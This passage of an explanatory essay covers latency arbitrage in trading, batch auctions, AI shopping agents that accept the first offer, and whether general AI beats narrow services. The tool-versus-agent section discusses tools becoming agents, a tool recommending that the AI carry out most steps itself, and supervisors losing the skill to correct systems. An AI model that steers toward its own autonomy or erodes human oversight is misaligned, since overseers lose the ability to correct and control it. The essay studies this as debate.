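Aquilina and colleagues also measured how prices moved after each trade. A trader who accepts a waiting quote pays half the spread, so they make money only if the price then moves in their favour by more than that. In FTSE 100 races, the price moved by an average of 5.11 basis points within ten seconds and the half-spread was 3.18, so the winning orders gained about 1.93 basis points on average. Outside races, the price moved by 3.15 and the half-spread was 3.29, so the average order lost about 0.14.

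Orders in races made money over ten seconds, and the rest did not. Ten seconds is far too short to judge an investor who has studied a company's accounts and plans to hold its shares for a year. These figures show what speed earns in the contests where it matters most, but are little guide to the long-run value of knowing more.

Being fast and being well informed are also hard to tell apart at short intervals. Suppose one firm understands a signal 5 milliseconds before its rivals. By the time the rivals understand it, they can see that the stale quote has gone, so they send nothing and no race appears in the data. The winner had private information for only 5 milliseconds, and Aquilina and colleagues describe such cases as a grey area.

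Speed gives a market maker little protection. The six firms that won the most races lost 1.70 basis points when other traders accepted their quotes in races, compared with 1.93 for everyone else. The six tried to cancel in about 35% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 8% for the others. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that even a fast market maker often learns of the trade before it works out that its quote is stale. Outside races, both groups earned a small profit from their quotes.

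### The fastest firm and the runners-up

The six leading firms won 82% of races and also accounted for more than 80% of the losses. A very fast firm can compete in these races, but it still often loses to another very fast firm.

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether a firm's speed rank matters more than its absolute speed. They followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. To measure a firm's latency, they timed the gap between somebody accepting its waiting quote and the firm sending its own order in the same share, then took roughly the shortest gap each month.

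After adjusting for trading style and position size, they estimated that firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day in these shares. Firms in the top five earned about 15,500 more, and the fastest earned a further 24,600, for a total of about 51,000 kronor a day. That is nearly five times what firms outside the top five earned. Once the model included speed rank, absolute latency no longer had a significant effect.

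The fastest firms earned more because they traded more, not because they made more on each krona traded. They took no more risk relative to their revenue than other firms. Baron and colleagues conclude that the fastest firms reached more of the opportunities first, but were no better than the others at interpreting information in any one trade.

Fast firms may earn more only because skilled firms also buy fast equipment. To check this, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections to firms whose computers sat beside its own. Firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their revenue more than those that moved down. But the comparison covers only seven cases, three that moved up and four that moved down, so it is suggestive at best.

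Revenue stayed as concentrated as before, even though the fastest firms' latency fell from about 62 microseconds to 10 over the five years and new firms entered the market. The new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had predicted in 2015 that competition would not eliminate the profits from being fastest, because some firm is always first, however fast the market becomes.

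All 16 firms were high-frequency traders, so the study compares fast traders with each other, not with investors who take a day to reach a better decision. Only about half of the firms reacted at close to the fastest possible speed. The average latency across all 16 was about 25 milliseconds, thousands of times what the leader's was by 2014. Some of these firms may have used their computing power to combine news and order data instead of competing on speed.

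An earlier study of US share-index futures suggests that speed and prediction can work together. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) found revenue concentrated in a few firms that were faster and mostly accepted other traders' quotes. CIO's *High-Frequency Trading* reports that these aggressive firms largely lost money over the shortest periods and made it back by predicting prices over longer ones. They earned an average annualised return of 122%, against 26% for firms that mostly waited for others to trade with them. If that is right, the aggressive firms needed to predict prices well in addition to being fast.

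### Virtu, Renaissance and the trouble with comparing firms

Some trading firms, such as Virtu, have a reputation for speed. Others, such as XTX Markets, Jane Street and Renaissance Technologies, are better known for prediction. Comparing their revenues can't show whether speed or information earns more, because the firms differ in too many other ways.

A firm's profits depend on its capital, products and risk as well as its skill. A firm that earns $200 million by holding $10 billion of bonds overnight may be worse at prediction than one that earns $50 million with $100 million of its own money. A good year for options can raise the profits of a firm that trades them, even if its skill hasn't changed. A firm that ends each day holding almost nothing can't lose much overnight, while one that holds large positions may report excellent profits for years and then lose them in a week. The Swedish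 study avoids some of these problems by comparing firms trading the same shares on the same days and checking how much risk they took.

Public accounts show that fast trading has been very profitable. Baron and colleagues examined filings from Virtu, Flow Traders, Jump Trading, GETCO and KCG (the successor to Knight Capital), covering various years between 2009 and 2015. Profits were between 27% and 65% of trading revenue. In 2014, KCG had twice Virtu's trading revenue but spent a larger share of it on fixed costs, which include technology and communications (23%, compared with 18% at Virtu).

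Virtu, a speed firm, and Renaissance, a prediction firm, have reported almost the same success rate. Aquilina and colleagues cite Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, who said "We're right 50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions. Virtu's chief executive said that around 51–52% of its trades made money. Yet Virtu also told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

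The law of large numbers explains how both of Virtu's figures can be true. Suppose each trade wins or loses $1 and 51.5% of trades win, so the average profit is 3 cents per trade. A firm that makes 100 independent trades a day will lose money on about a third of days. A firm that makes 11,000 will earn about $330 on an average day and lose money on only about one day in 1,200.

Speed mostly raises the number of trades a firm makes, as in Sweden, and better prediction raises its average profit per trade, so a firm can make a lot of money either way. A firm that already makes 11,000 trades a day would double its profit by raising its success rate from 51.5% to 53%, as long as its orders don't start to move prices against it.

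### Batch auctions and speed bumps

The profit from speed also depends on the exchange's rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim attribute latency arbitrage to two of these rules together: trading is continuous, and orders are processed one at a time. Even if every firm receives a signal at the same instant and uses identical equipment, the exchange has to process one firm's message first, and that firm takes the gain.

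They proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and processes them together at a single price. If a signal arrives during the interval, a market maker has until the interval ends to cancel its stale quote. Firms that want to trade against that quote have to outbid each other, so the gain goes to the one that offers the best price.

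Frequent batch auctions make a lead of a few microseconds nearly worthless, but being whole seconds faster still matters. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another and batches last a tenth of a second. The lead matters only if a signal arrives so close to the end of a batch that only the faster firm makes the deadline. For signals that arrive at random times, that happens about once in 10,000. A market maker still has to react within the interval, however, and a system that reasons for 19 seconds would miss 190 batches.

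Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by about 17%. They applied a model to trades in the existing continuous market. If an exchange switched away from continuous trading, traders might change their behaviour in ways the model omits. The figure also depends on how a race is defined, ranging from 9.5% with a window of 100 microseconds to about 42% with 3 milliseconds.

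A speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange adds a short delay to incoming orders but keeps trading continuously. This protects market makers only if their quotes can change before the delayed orders arrive, for example because cancellations skip the delay. Delaying every message equally would do little in a race on that exchange, since the messages would arrive in the same order as before. In the London data, the winner led by about 200 microseconds or less in more than 90% of races. If buy orders waited 350 microseconds and cancellations went straight through, a cancellation that had narrowly lost would usually win.

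A delay that favours market makers could also let them advertise attractive prices and withdraw them whenever a large order was on its way, so investors might not get the quoted price. Several exchanges, including IEX and the Chicago Stock Exchange, have proposed speed bumps, and regulators have had to rule on some of them. Aquilina and colleagues report no broad consensus among regulators on what the rules should be.

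### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

In online retail, a speed advantage can raise prices for everyone. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied retailers that update prices at different rates, some more often than others. In their 2023 model, automated responses to rivals can push prices above the usual competitive level, even if the retailers never agree to cooperate.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two shops sell similar goods and have no costs. Each sells 100 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1.5 for every dollar of its rival's price. If both choose prices at the same time, each charges $40. Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other can respond within the hour. The slow shop has less reason to set a low price, because it knows its rival will immediately cut its own price in response.

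| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Either shop, both choosing at once | $40.00 | $3,200 |
| Slow shop, rival responds | $47.83 | $3,288 |
| Fast shop | $42.93 | $3,687 |

The fast shop charges less than its rival and earns the most, but the slow shop also earns more than before, whereas in a race the slower firm would get nothing. Customers pay for both gains. The slow shop would have a reason not to upgrade, because matching its rival's speed could return both shops to $40.

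The fast shop needs only a short formula to choose its best response. The hard part is knowing the formula for customers' demand, which in practice a retailer would have to estimate from sales data. The retailer can do this well before the hourly price change, as in a hybrid system.

### AI buyers that take the first offer

Speed might also become valuable just because buyers don't wait. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to bargain for longer than people, because longer bargaining takes an agent only computing power. An agent could start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead. With buyers that patient, sellers would have little reason to answer first.

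Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found nearly the opposite in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some language models bought Mexican meals or building work for customers, and others represented the businesses. Buyers could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The score was this value minus the price paid. A meal with an average price of $20, bought for $18, would score $22, or −$18 if the customer had asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant had none.

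AI buyers chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case it was only 4.5 times. When choosing a building contractor, GPT-4.1 picked the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

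Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their products. That depends on how much buyers lost by taking the first offer. If the three offers were equally good, they lost nothing. A buyer might also have compared prices by message before asking its favourite restaurant for a formal offer, and then the first offer would often be the best.

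In the same market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score when the software showed buyers the three best-matching businesses. They could hardly have done so if speed of reply had overridden price and quality altogether. But when buyers had to search for themselves, getting 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that buyers contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer.

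Tests of newer models give mixed results. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models, including GPT-5.4, chose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Each task appeared twice, with the order of the hotels reversed. Five small or older models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features to varying degrees, and their preferences affected the prices they paid. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

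Kireyev's buyers, however, saw all the options at once, so they never had to decide whether to wait for another offer. Bansal and colleagues had already found that the stronger models of 2025 were little affected by the order of search results but strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Good results on a list of hotels therefore don't show that models have stopped favouring the first offer.

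The language models in Struski and colleagues' 2026 auction had the opposite problem. They held out for a better price and missed many profitable deals. But they were bargaining in an open market, not choosing between sellers. To test that choice directly, researchers could send buyers an acceptable offer at once and a clearly better one a minute later, then record which they took. If buyers kept choosing the first, a marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline, then show them together, much as a batch auction does with orders.

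## Would one general system beat many narrow ones run by people?

A firm can buy narrow systems that have both speed and good judgment, as the chess engine Stockfish does. But a narrow system can't do work outside its field, so something else, at present usually a person, has to divide a job among the tools, connect their results and handle whatever they don't cover.

A person with a set of narrow tools can already handle a very wide range of work. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people with computers, and people in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do. A general AI system would therefore compete with people and tools that together are already fairly general, and it would have to combine narrow abilities better or more cheaply than people do.

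### Many services instead of one agent

The best-known plan for doing without a general agent is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler (2019) describes in *Reframing Superintelligence*. The report starts from the idea that AI systems exist to perform tasks. One service might translate documents and another might design machine parts. Together, such services could eventually cover every task people want to automate, including developing new services. The collection as a whole would be general, without any single system needing to plan across every field.

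Drexler claims that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any mental work a person can do) would offer "no compelling value" beyond this. A customer who needs a translation and a machine part can get them from two bounded services, compare rival suppliers, and use one service to check another. Drexler also expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because competition gives them little incentive to hand these over. He sees human oversight of design work as a source of value. If software draws up fifty floor plans for a house, the owners' preference for one of them is part of what makes the result good.

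A bounded service can still know a lot. Drexler argues that a translation service would benefit from extensive knowledge of the world, and could have it while only translating. He doesn't claim such services would be safe, since they could help malicious people or make it easier to build dangerous agents.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought the model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. The fit is only partial, because one language model can translate, write code and summarise a contract, whereas CAIS suggests a separate service for each. Critics also point out that bounded services don't satisfy an owner who wants to tell a system to go and make money without first thinking of a business. Services can supply everything the business needs, but the owner still has to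 work out what to ask for.

### Can a generalist ever beat a specialist?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a specialist should beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. Their main reason is that resources are finite. A developer who spends a whole budget on one task can do more for it than one who spreads the same budget over a thousand.

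Training one network on several tasks can also do harm, because two tasks may require opposite changes to the network's adjustable numbers, so that training on one worsens performance on the other. Researchers call this negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each input to a part of the network that specialises in that kind of input. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that even apparently general systems work best by specialising internally. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold unless part of it specialised in proteins.

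Another argument for narrow systems relies on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem matters little here, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, while the problems that people pay to solve have a lot in common. Contracts, tax returns and medical notes all contain sentences, dates and numbers, so one system can do well on all three and do worse only on problems that nobody needs to solve.

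The argument from finite resources is stronger, but it assumes equal budgets. A general system with a hundred times the budget might beat a specialist at the specialist's own task. AlphaFold shows how much a system built for one task can achieve, but it didn't have to beat a general system with a larger budget.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people don't have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap software beats him, so in their view he is good at chess only by low human standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.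 A customer has little reason to care who is right, because the work they need a system to do is also a tiny share of possible problems.

They recommend "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. If such a system could learn any office job in an hour, most employers would call it general, whatever its internal structure. The proposal is therefore a stronger argument for giving a general system specialised parts than for not wanting one at all.

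### A ten-hour job

Even if the specialist always wins at its own task, its side may still lose, because most jobs contain more than one task. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, using Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If a fraction f of a job can't be sped up, speeding up the rest makes the whole job at most 1/f times as fast. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives the limit as four times if a quarter of the job can't be sped up, and ten times if a tenth can't. Gwern's example is a trading program with a human overseer. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

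Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. Narrow software can do eight hours of that work 100 times as fast, but the person still spends two hours on the rest, perhaps finding out what the client wants and handling unusual cases.

| Who does the job | Eight-hour part | Two-hour part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Person with narrow software | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 |
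| Person with infinitely fast software | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| General system with narrow software | 0.08 | 1 | 1.08 |
| General system alone | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 |

Once the person has the narrow software, their own work takes up 96% of the remaining time. Making the software infinitely fast would save only another five minutes. A general system that does the person's part in one hour would cut the total almost in half.

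In the last row, the general system works without the software and is ten times slower than the software at the eight-hour part. It still finishes before the person who has the software, and would fall behind only if it were more than about 13.5 times slower. So even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about every individual task, the general system could still finish the whole job first. It would rarely need to work without the software anyway, because it can run the same programs as the person it is competing with.

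Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a related result with a simple model of people working with AI agents. A project consists of many small decisions, and a person has to make the ones that are new to the agent. If 5% are new, a person makes 50 decisions in a project of 1,000 and 500 in a project of 10,000. A better agent might halve the percentage, but human effort would still grow in proportion to the size of the project. It stops growing only when nothing is new to the agent. The model has no stage between proportional growth and no growth, so the last few percent matter a great deal in very large projects. This result depends on Liang's assumption that the work of specifying, checking and correcting also grows with the size of the project.

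Gwern gives "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines, as an example of people's contribution shrinking. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to engines and won by choosing well among the moves that several engines suggested. By around 2007, human errors, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* similarly notes that although a calculator makes a person much better at arithmetic, a person with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays no better than AlphaGo alone.

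These cases show that narrow software can make the person unnecessary. A general system is worth most when the leftover work is varied and hard to predict. If the two hours consist of one recurring step, such as reading handwritten forms, another narrow program can do it. But if they consist of forty small problems, and the next job brings forty different ones, somebody would have to build a program for each, including problems that come up only once.

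### Inspections, permits and wet concrete

Some slow steps would remain even if a general system did all the thinking. Suppose 1.5 of the person's two hours are spent on a site inspection that the law requires a licensed engineer to do. The general system can then take over only the other half hour. If it does that work in 15 minutes, the total falls from 2.08 hours to 1.83, a saving of 12% instead of 48%. If the job also needs a permit that takes six weeks, the client won't notice the time saved.

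Liability has a similar effect. A hospital may insist that a doctor approve each diagnosis so that someone is accountable for mistakes, even if the doctor rarely changes anything. Amdahl's law therefore limits the general system as well as the narrow ones, and the general system has an advantage only in steps that people do now and that a machine could do and would be allowed to do. People can change a law or an insurance contract, as trading firms did when they stopped approving individual orders, but a general system would have to wait just as long for concrete to harden.

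The size of the advantage should therefore vary a lot by field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that thinking and routine mathematical work make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could make progress there about ten times as fast. By the same formula, a science that spends half its time waiting for experiments could at most double its speed. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern also applies Amdahl's law, to an imaginary room that gives its occupant extra time to think. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly because the rest of science doesn't speed up, but thinks AI would avoid most of its other disadvantages and could make good use of extra speed.

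Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same, but people with faster tools often do more ambitious work. A chemist whose software assesses a molecule in a second instead of an hour will probably assess far more molecules, and may spend just as long on the project but get a much better drug. Faster narrow software can therefore be valuable even when it saves hardly any time, which weakens the argument for replacing the person.

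How much a general system would improve on narrow ones run by people depends on the fraction of work that has to stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* is named after this fraction, which nobody knows. If it is 2%, a general system that could do the other 98% would be worth a great deal. If it is 40%, such a system could make work at most two and a half times as fast, and people with narrow tools might already be close to that.

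### Tools and agents

The person may also stay in the loop for safety. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this possibility in a 2012 critique of an AI safety institute. He distinguished tool AI, which works out the best action and shows it to the user, from agent AI, which also carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default.

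Gwern's essay replies to this idea, and Amdahl's law is only part of its argument. Customers want results, so they would prefer a system that takes them to their destination over one that gives them excellent directions. People who supervise a good system also lose the skills they need to correct it, much as drivers come to follow their satnav without thinking. Eventually the supervisors may introduce more errors than they catch.

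Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients in a fixed-size trial. A neural network can also choose which part of an image to examine closely, which examples to study next, or how long to compute. Since an agent can act as a tool by only communicating, the best agent is in principle at least as good as the best tool.

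That last step needs qualifications, some of which Gwern supplies. The agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for its experiments to produce benefits. The argument also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company has to choose between the ones it can build. A person can ignore a tool's mistaken suggestion but may be unable to recover money that an agent has paid by mistake. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

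Many of the useful actions on Gwern's list also require little freedom. A program that selects its own training examples doesn't need access to a bank account. High-frequency trading programs are some of the most autonomous AI systems in use, and their owners still restrict them to a few kinds of action. Designers have many options between a system that only gives advice and one that can do anything.

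The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives Gwern a different answer. He agrees that agents are useful and that people needn't always be involved, but argues that tools and agents will specialise. A language model learns from trillions of examples of text, more than it could learn from if it had to act in the world and wait for the outcome each time. Barak therefore compares the trained predictor to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. He estimates that the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing in a trading agent built on GPT-4, with a thin layer on top that makes it act. The share is probably lower for newer models, because developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning.

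If Barak is right, turning a tool into an agent takes little extra work once the predictor exists, which makes it harder to keep tools from becoming agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself might recommend the change. Someone who asks a very capable tool for the best plan may get one in which the AI carries out most of the steps, because the AI is the most capable resource its owner has.

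Whether a system acts on its own is separate from how many kinds of problem it can handle. A trading program is a narrow agent, while a chatbot that can discuss almost anything but only produces text is a general tool. Gwern's case for agents therefore supports autonomy more directly than generality, and a company could accept the whole argument and still run many narrow agents instead of one general one.

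### Is generality more than a list of skills?

*Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* proposes a "subtraction test": if we had every ability that AGI promises, but in separate narrow models, would anything of value be missing? The essay's tentative answer is no. It argues that people who say they want generality really want particular abilities, such as adaptability or the transfer of knowledge between tasks.

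A buyer can agree with this and still pay for generality without valuing it for its own sake. The test also assumes that somebody has already listed and built all the abilities, but an important reason to want a general system is that some future tasks aren't on anyone's list. The essay's answer to this is that generality may not be the same as adaptability, since bacteria are extremely adaptable without being general. But bacteria adapt as populations over many generations, in which most of the failures die, so a firm that needs an answer this afternoon can't use their method.

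The essay also compares two systems. One has 1,000 abilities and can't extend any of them, while the other has 100 abilities and can extend them to slightly unfamiliar tasks. Which is better depends on whether the extensions can be chained, so that each newly learned task helps with the next. A simple calculation shows how sharply the answer can change. Suppose each ability leads on average to r new ones, each of those leads to r more, and so on. When r is below 1, the total settles at

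100 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the second system ends up with only 200 abilities, so the broad but rigid one stays far ahead. With r at 0.9, they tie at 1,000. If r is 1 or more, the second system's abilities grow without limit. A small improvement in transfer can therefore add a huge number of abilities when r is near 1, but very few when r is much lower. Nobody has measured r for real systems, and it probably varies between fields.

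### Shared learning and what it costs

Transfer also affects cost. *Does generality pay?* suggests comparing the total cost of developing and using a suite of narrow systems with that of one general system that does the same jobs equally well. It proposes doing this for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and the best specialised language programs of the time.

The savings from using one general system depend on how much training the tasks share, how much more each use costs, and how often the system is used. Suppose ten office tasks each require $100 million of training, $80 million of it on things all ten share, such as grammar and everyday facts. Ten separate systems would cost $1 billion to train. One general system would need the shared training only once, so it would cost $280 million and save $720 million. But it would be larger than any of the specialists, and if each use cost a cent more,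 the saving would be gone after 72 billion uses. Negative transfer, where training on one task worsens performance on another, would reduce the saving further.

A developer could save the same $720 million on the suite of specialists by training the common part once, copying it ten times and adapting each copy to one task. In a comment on *Does generality pay?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel describes this possibility. If a trillion Shakespearean sonnets existed, he says, the best way to build a sonnet-writing program would be to train it on nothing else. Shakespeare wrote only 154, so the program has to learn English from other texts first. The developer can then turn the general model into a specialist before selling it. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* compares narrow AI to the body's specialised cells, which outnumber stem cells by about 150 million to one. This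 also fits Garfinkel's point, because specialised cells develop from less specialised ones.

Shared learning is therefore a reason to train general models, but it doesn't settle whether customers should use them in that form. Garfinkel mentions two more direct reasons to use general models. Connecting several systems takes effort, just as three people cooking a meal together have to agree on who does what. And if a firm doesn't know which tasks will come up, finding or building a specialized system for each one may be slow and expensive.

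Suppose a narrow system costs $5,000 to build and each use of it is worth $200. A firm needs 25 uses to recover the cost, so it won't build one for a task that comes up only twice. A general system can try the task immediately. Garfinkel expects defenders of CAIS to reply that automated development could make new specialists very cheaply, but he is unsure whether this is convincing. If a specialist cost $50, a single use would more than cover it. But a service that can produce a competent specialist for any task within minutes is effectively a general system. Drexler more or less accepts this, since he treats general intelligence as equivalent to the general ability to develop new capabilities.

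*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* argues that one large model will absorb the specialists. It says developers regularly announce a medical or legal model that beats the leading general ones, and a new general model overtakes it a few months later, though it admits exceptions such as Go. It also argues that AI systems can share skills by copying the numbers in their networks, whereas people have to teach each other slowly and so need to divide up their work.

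Several readers disagreed. Even the best general model needs information about a particular company's clients, documents and habits, and can take in only a limited amount at once. A firm might therefore run many copies of one model, each with different information, much like a team of specialists. Another reader compared copied skills to copied software, where fitting the pieces together is expensive and a bad component can do damage.

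General systems are also harder to check. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that developers can thoroughly test a program with a few functions, but not one that is supposed to do anything. If a company uses one model for forty jobs, a single flaw may affect all forty at once. The same essay says that most companies use simple models because they are good enough, though a small lead in quality can be worth a lot in markets such as web search, where the best product takes most of the profit. *Alchemy doesn't scale*, an essay in the investment firm publication Air Street Press, predicts that the most powerful general models will be too expensive for many business uses.

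### Chips and the Bitter Lesson

Computer hardware has already been through a version of this contest. A general-purpose processor can run any program, while a special-purpose chip performs one kind of calculation much faster. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2021) describes how, for decades, a large market paid for improvements to general-purpose processors, and the improvements attracted more customers. As these improvements slowed, switching to specialised chips became worthwhile for more users, which left fewer customers to pay for improving the general ones.

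The rate of progress in general-purpose systems determines how long a specialist stays ahead. Suppose a special-purpose chip is ten times as fast as the best general-purpose one. If general-purpose chips improve by 50% a year, they catch up in less than six years. At 10% a year they take about 24 years, which leaves much more time to recover the cost of the special design. If general AI models overtake specialised ones within months, the AI market resembles the period of fast progress in processors. A slowdown in general models would give specialists a better chance.

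The history also gives some support to general systems. The specialised chips in greatest demand today are the ones that train and run large AI models. They perform a narrow range of arithmetic, and that specialisation has made it affordable to build and use models that can handle a huge range of tasks.

Computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a related conclusion from the history of AI software in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, those programs eventually lost to methods that relied on growing amounts of computation. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* treats Sutton's argument as a reason to bet against specialised models. *The case for artificial manifold intelligence*, which favours an ecosystem of specialised models, calls the argument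 the strongest theoretical objection to its own position.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. As computing power grows, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program will still do better if it works only on proteins. Sutton's examples favour general learning methods, which can produce narrow systems. AlphaZero fits this reading because it has a separate network for each game.

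Others doubt how far developers have given up on human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that people still design important features into learning systems, such as an image network's ability to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how much task-by-task work goes into the leading models. To improve a model's performance in a niche of finance or medicine, researchers may have to find, clean and rewrite large amounts of text. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. A typical person generalises to far more tasks with much less practice.

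If so, part of a language model's breadth comes from many separate training efforts that its developer has combined in one product. Customers still don't have to rebuild the system for each listed task. But on an unlisted one, they may find that the system is only a large collection of narrow skills. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* points out that slow learning matters less when a developer can train a system once for each task and copy it as often as needed. That works for tasks common enough to justify the training, but leaves rare ones to people or to a system that can learn on the job.

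## What do buyers pay for: generality, special skill or speed?

Sales figures show how much customers pay for general AI models, but not which property they are paying for. A company that sends a contract to a chatbot might want broad knowledge, skill at reading contracts, or a quick answer. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a one-sentence entry from 2024, suggests that AI systems with preferences of their own will often be commercially desirable, but gives no amounts. Amounts are now easier to find, and many come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A US company files this document before selling shares to the public.

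### Revenue and capital spending

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An amended filing put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but quarterly figures normally don't have to be.

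OpenAI isn't publicly traded, and its figures come mostly from unnamed sources. One of them put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report of a $10.9 billion operating loss for the same quarter. On these figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

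Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) are less reliable. Press reports in September put it near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says the figure later came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

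Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. The sum is rough because they have calculated revenue differently in the past.

Capital spending is several times larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. But these are plans, and the data centres also run web search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Adding capital spending to the laboratories' revenue would also count some money twice. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its suppliers. Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can come back to Amazon as rent for computers.

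Much of this spending is a bet on future customers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Those payments average more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion.

### How much of the money is for coding

Anthropic charges most customers for each token they use and calls this "pay-for-intelligence". These usage-based sales made up 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). A token costs the same whether the question is about tax law or gardening, so customers don't pay separately for breadth. Whether they value it has to be judged from what they use the models for.

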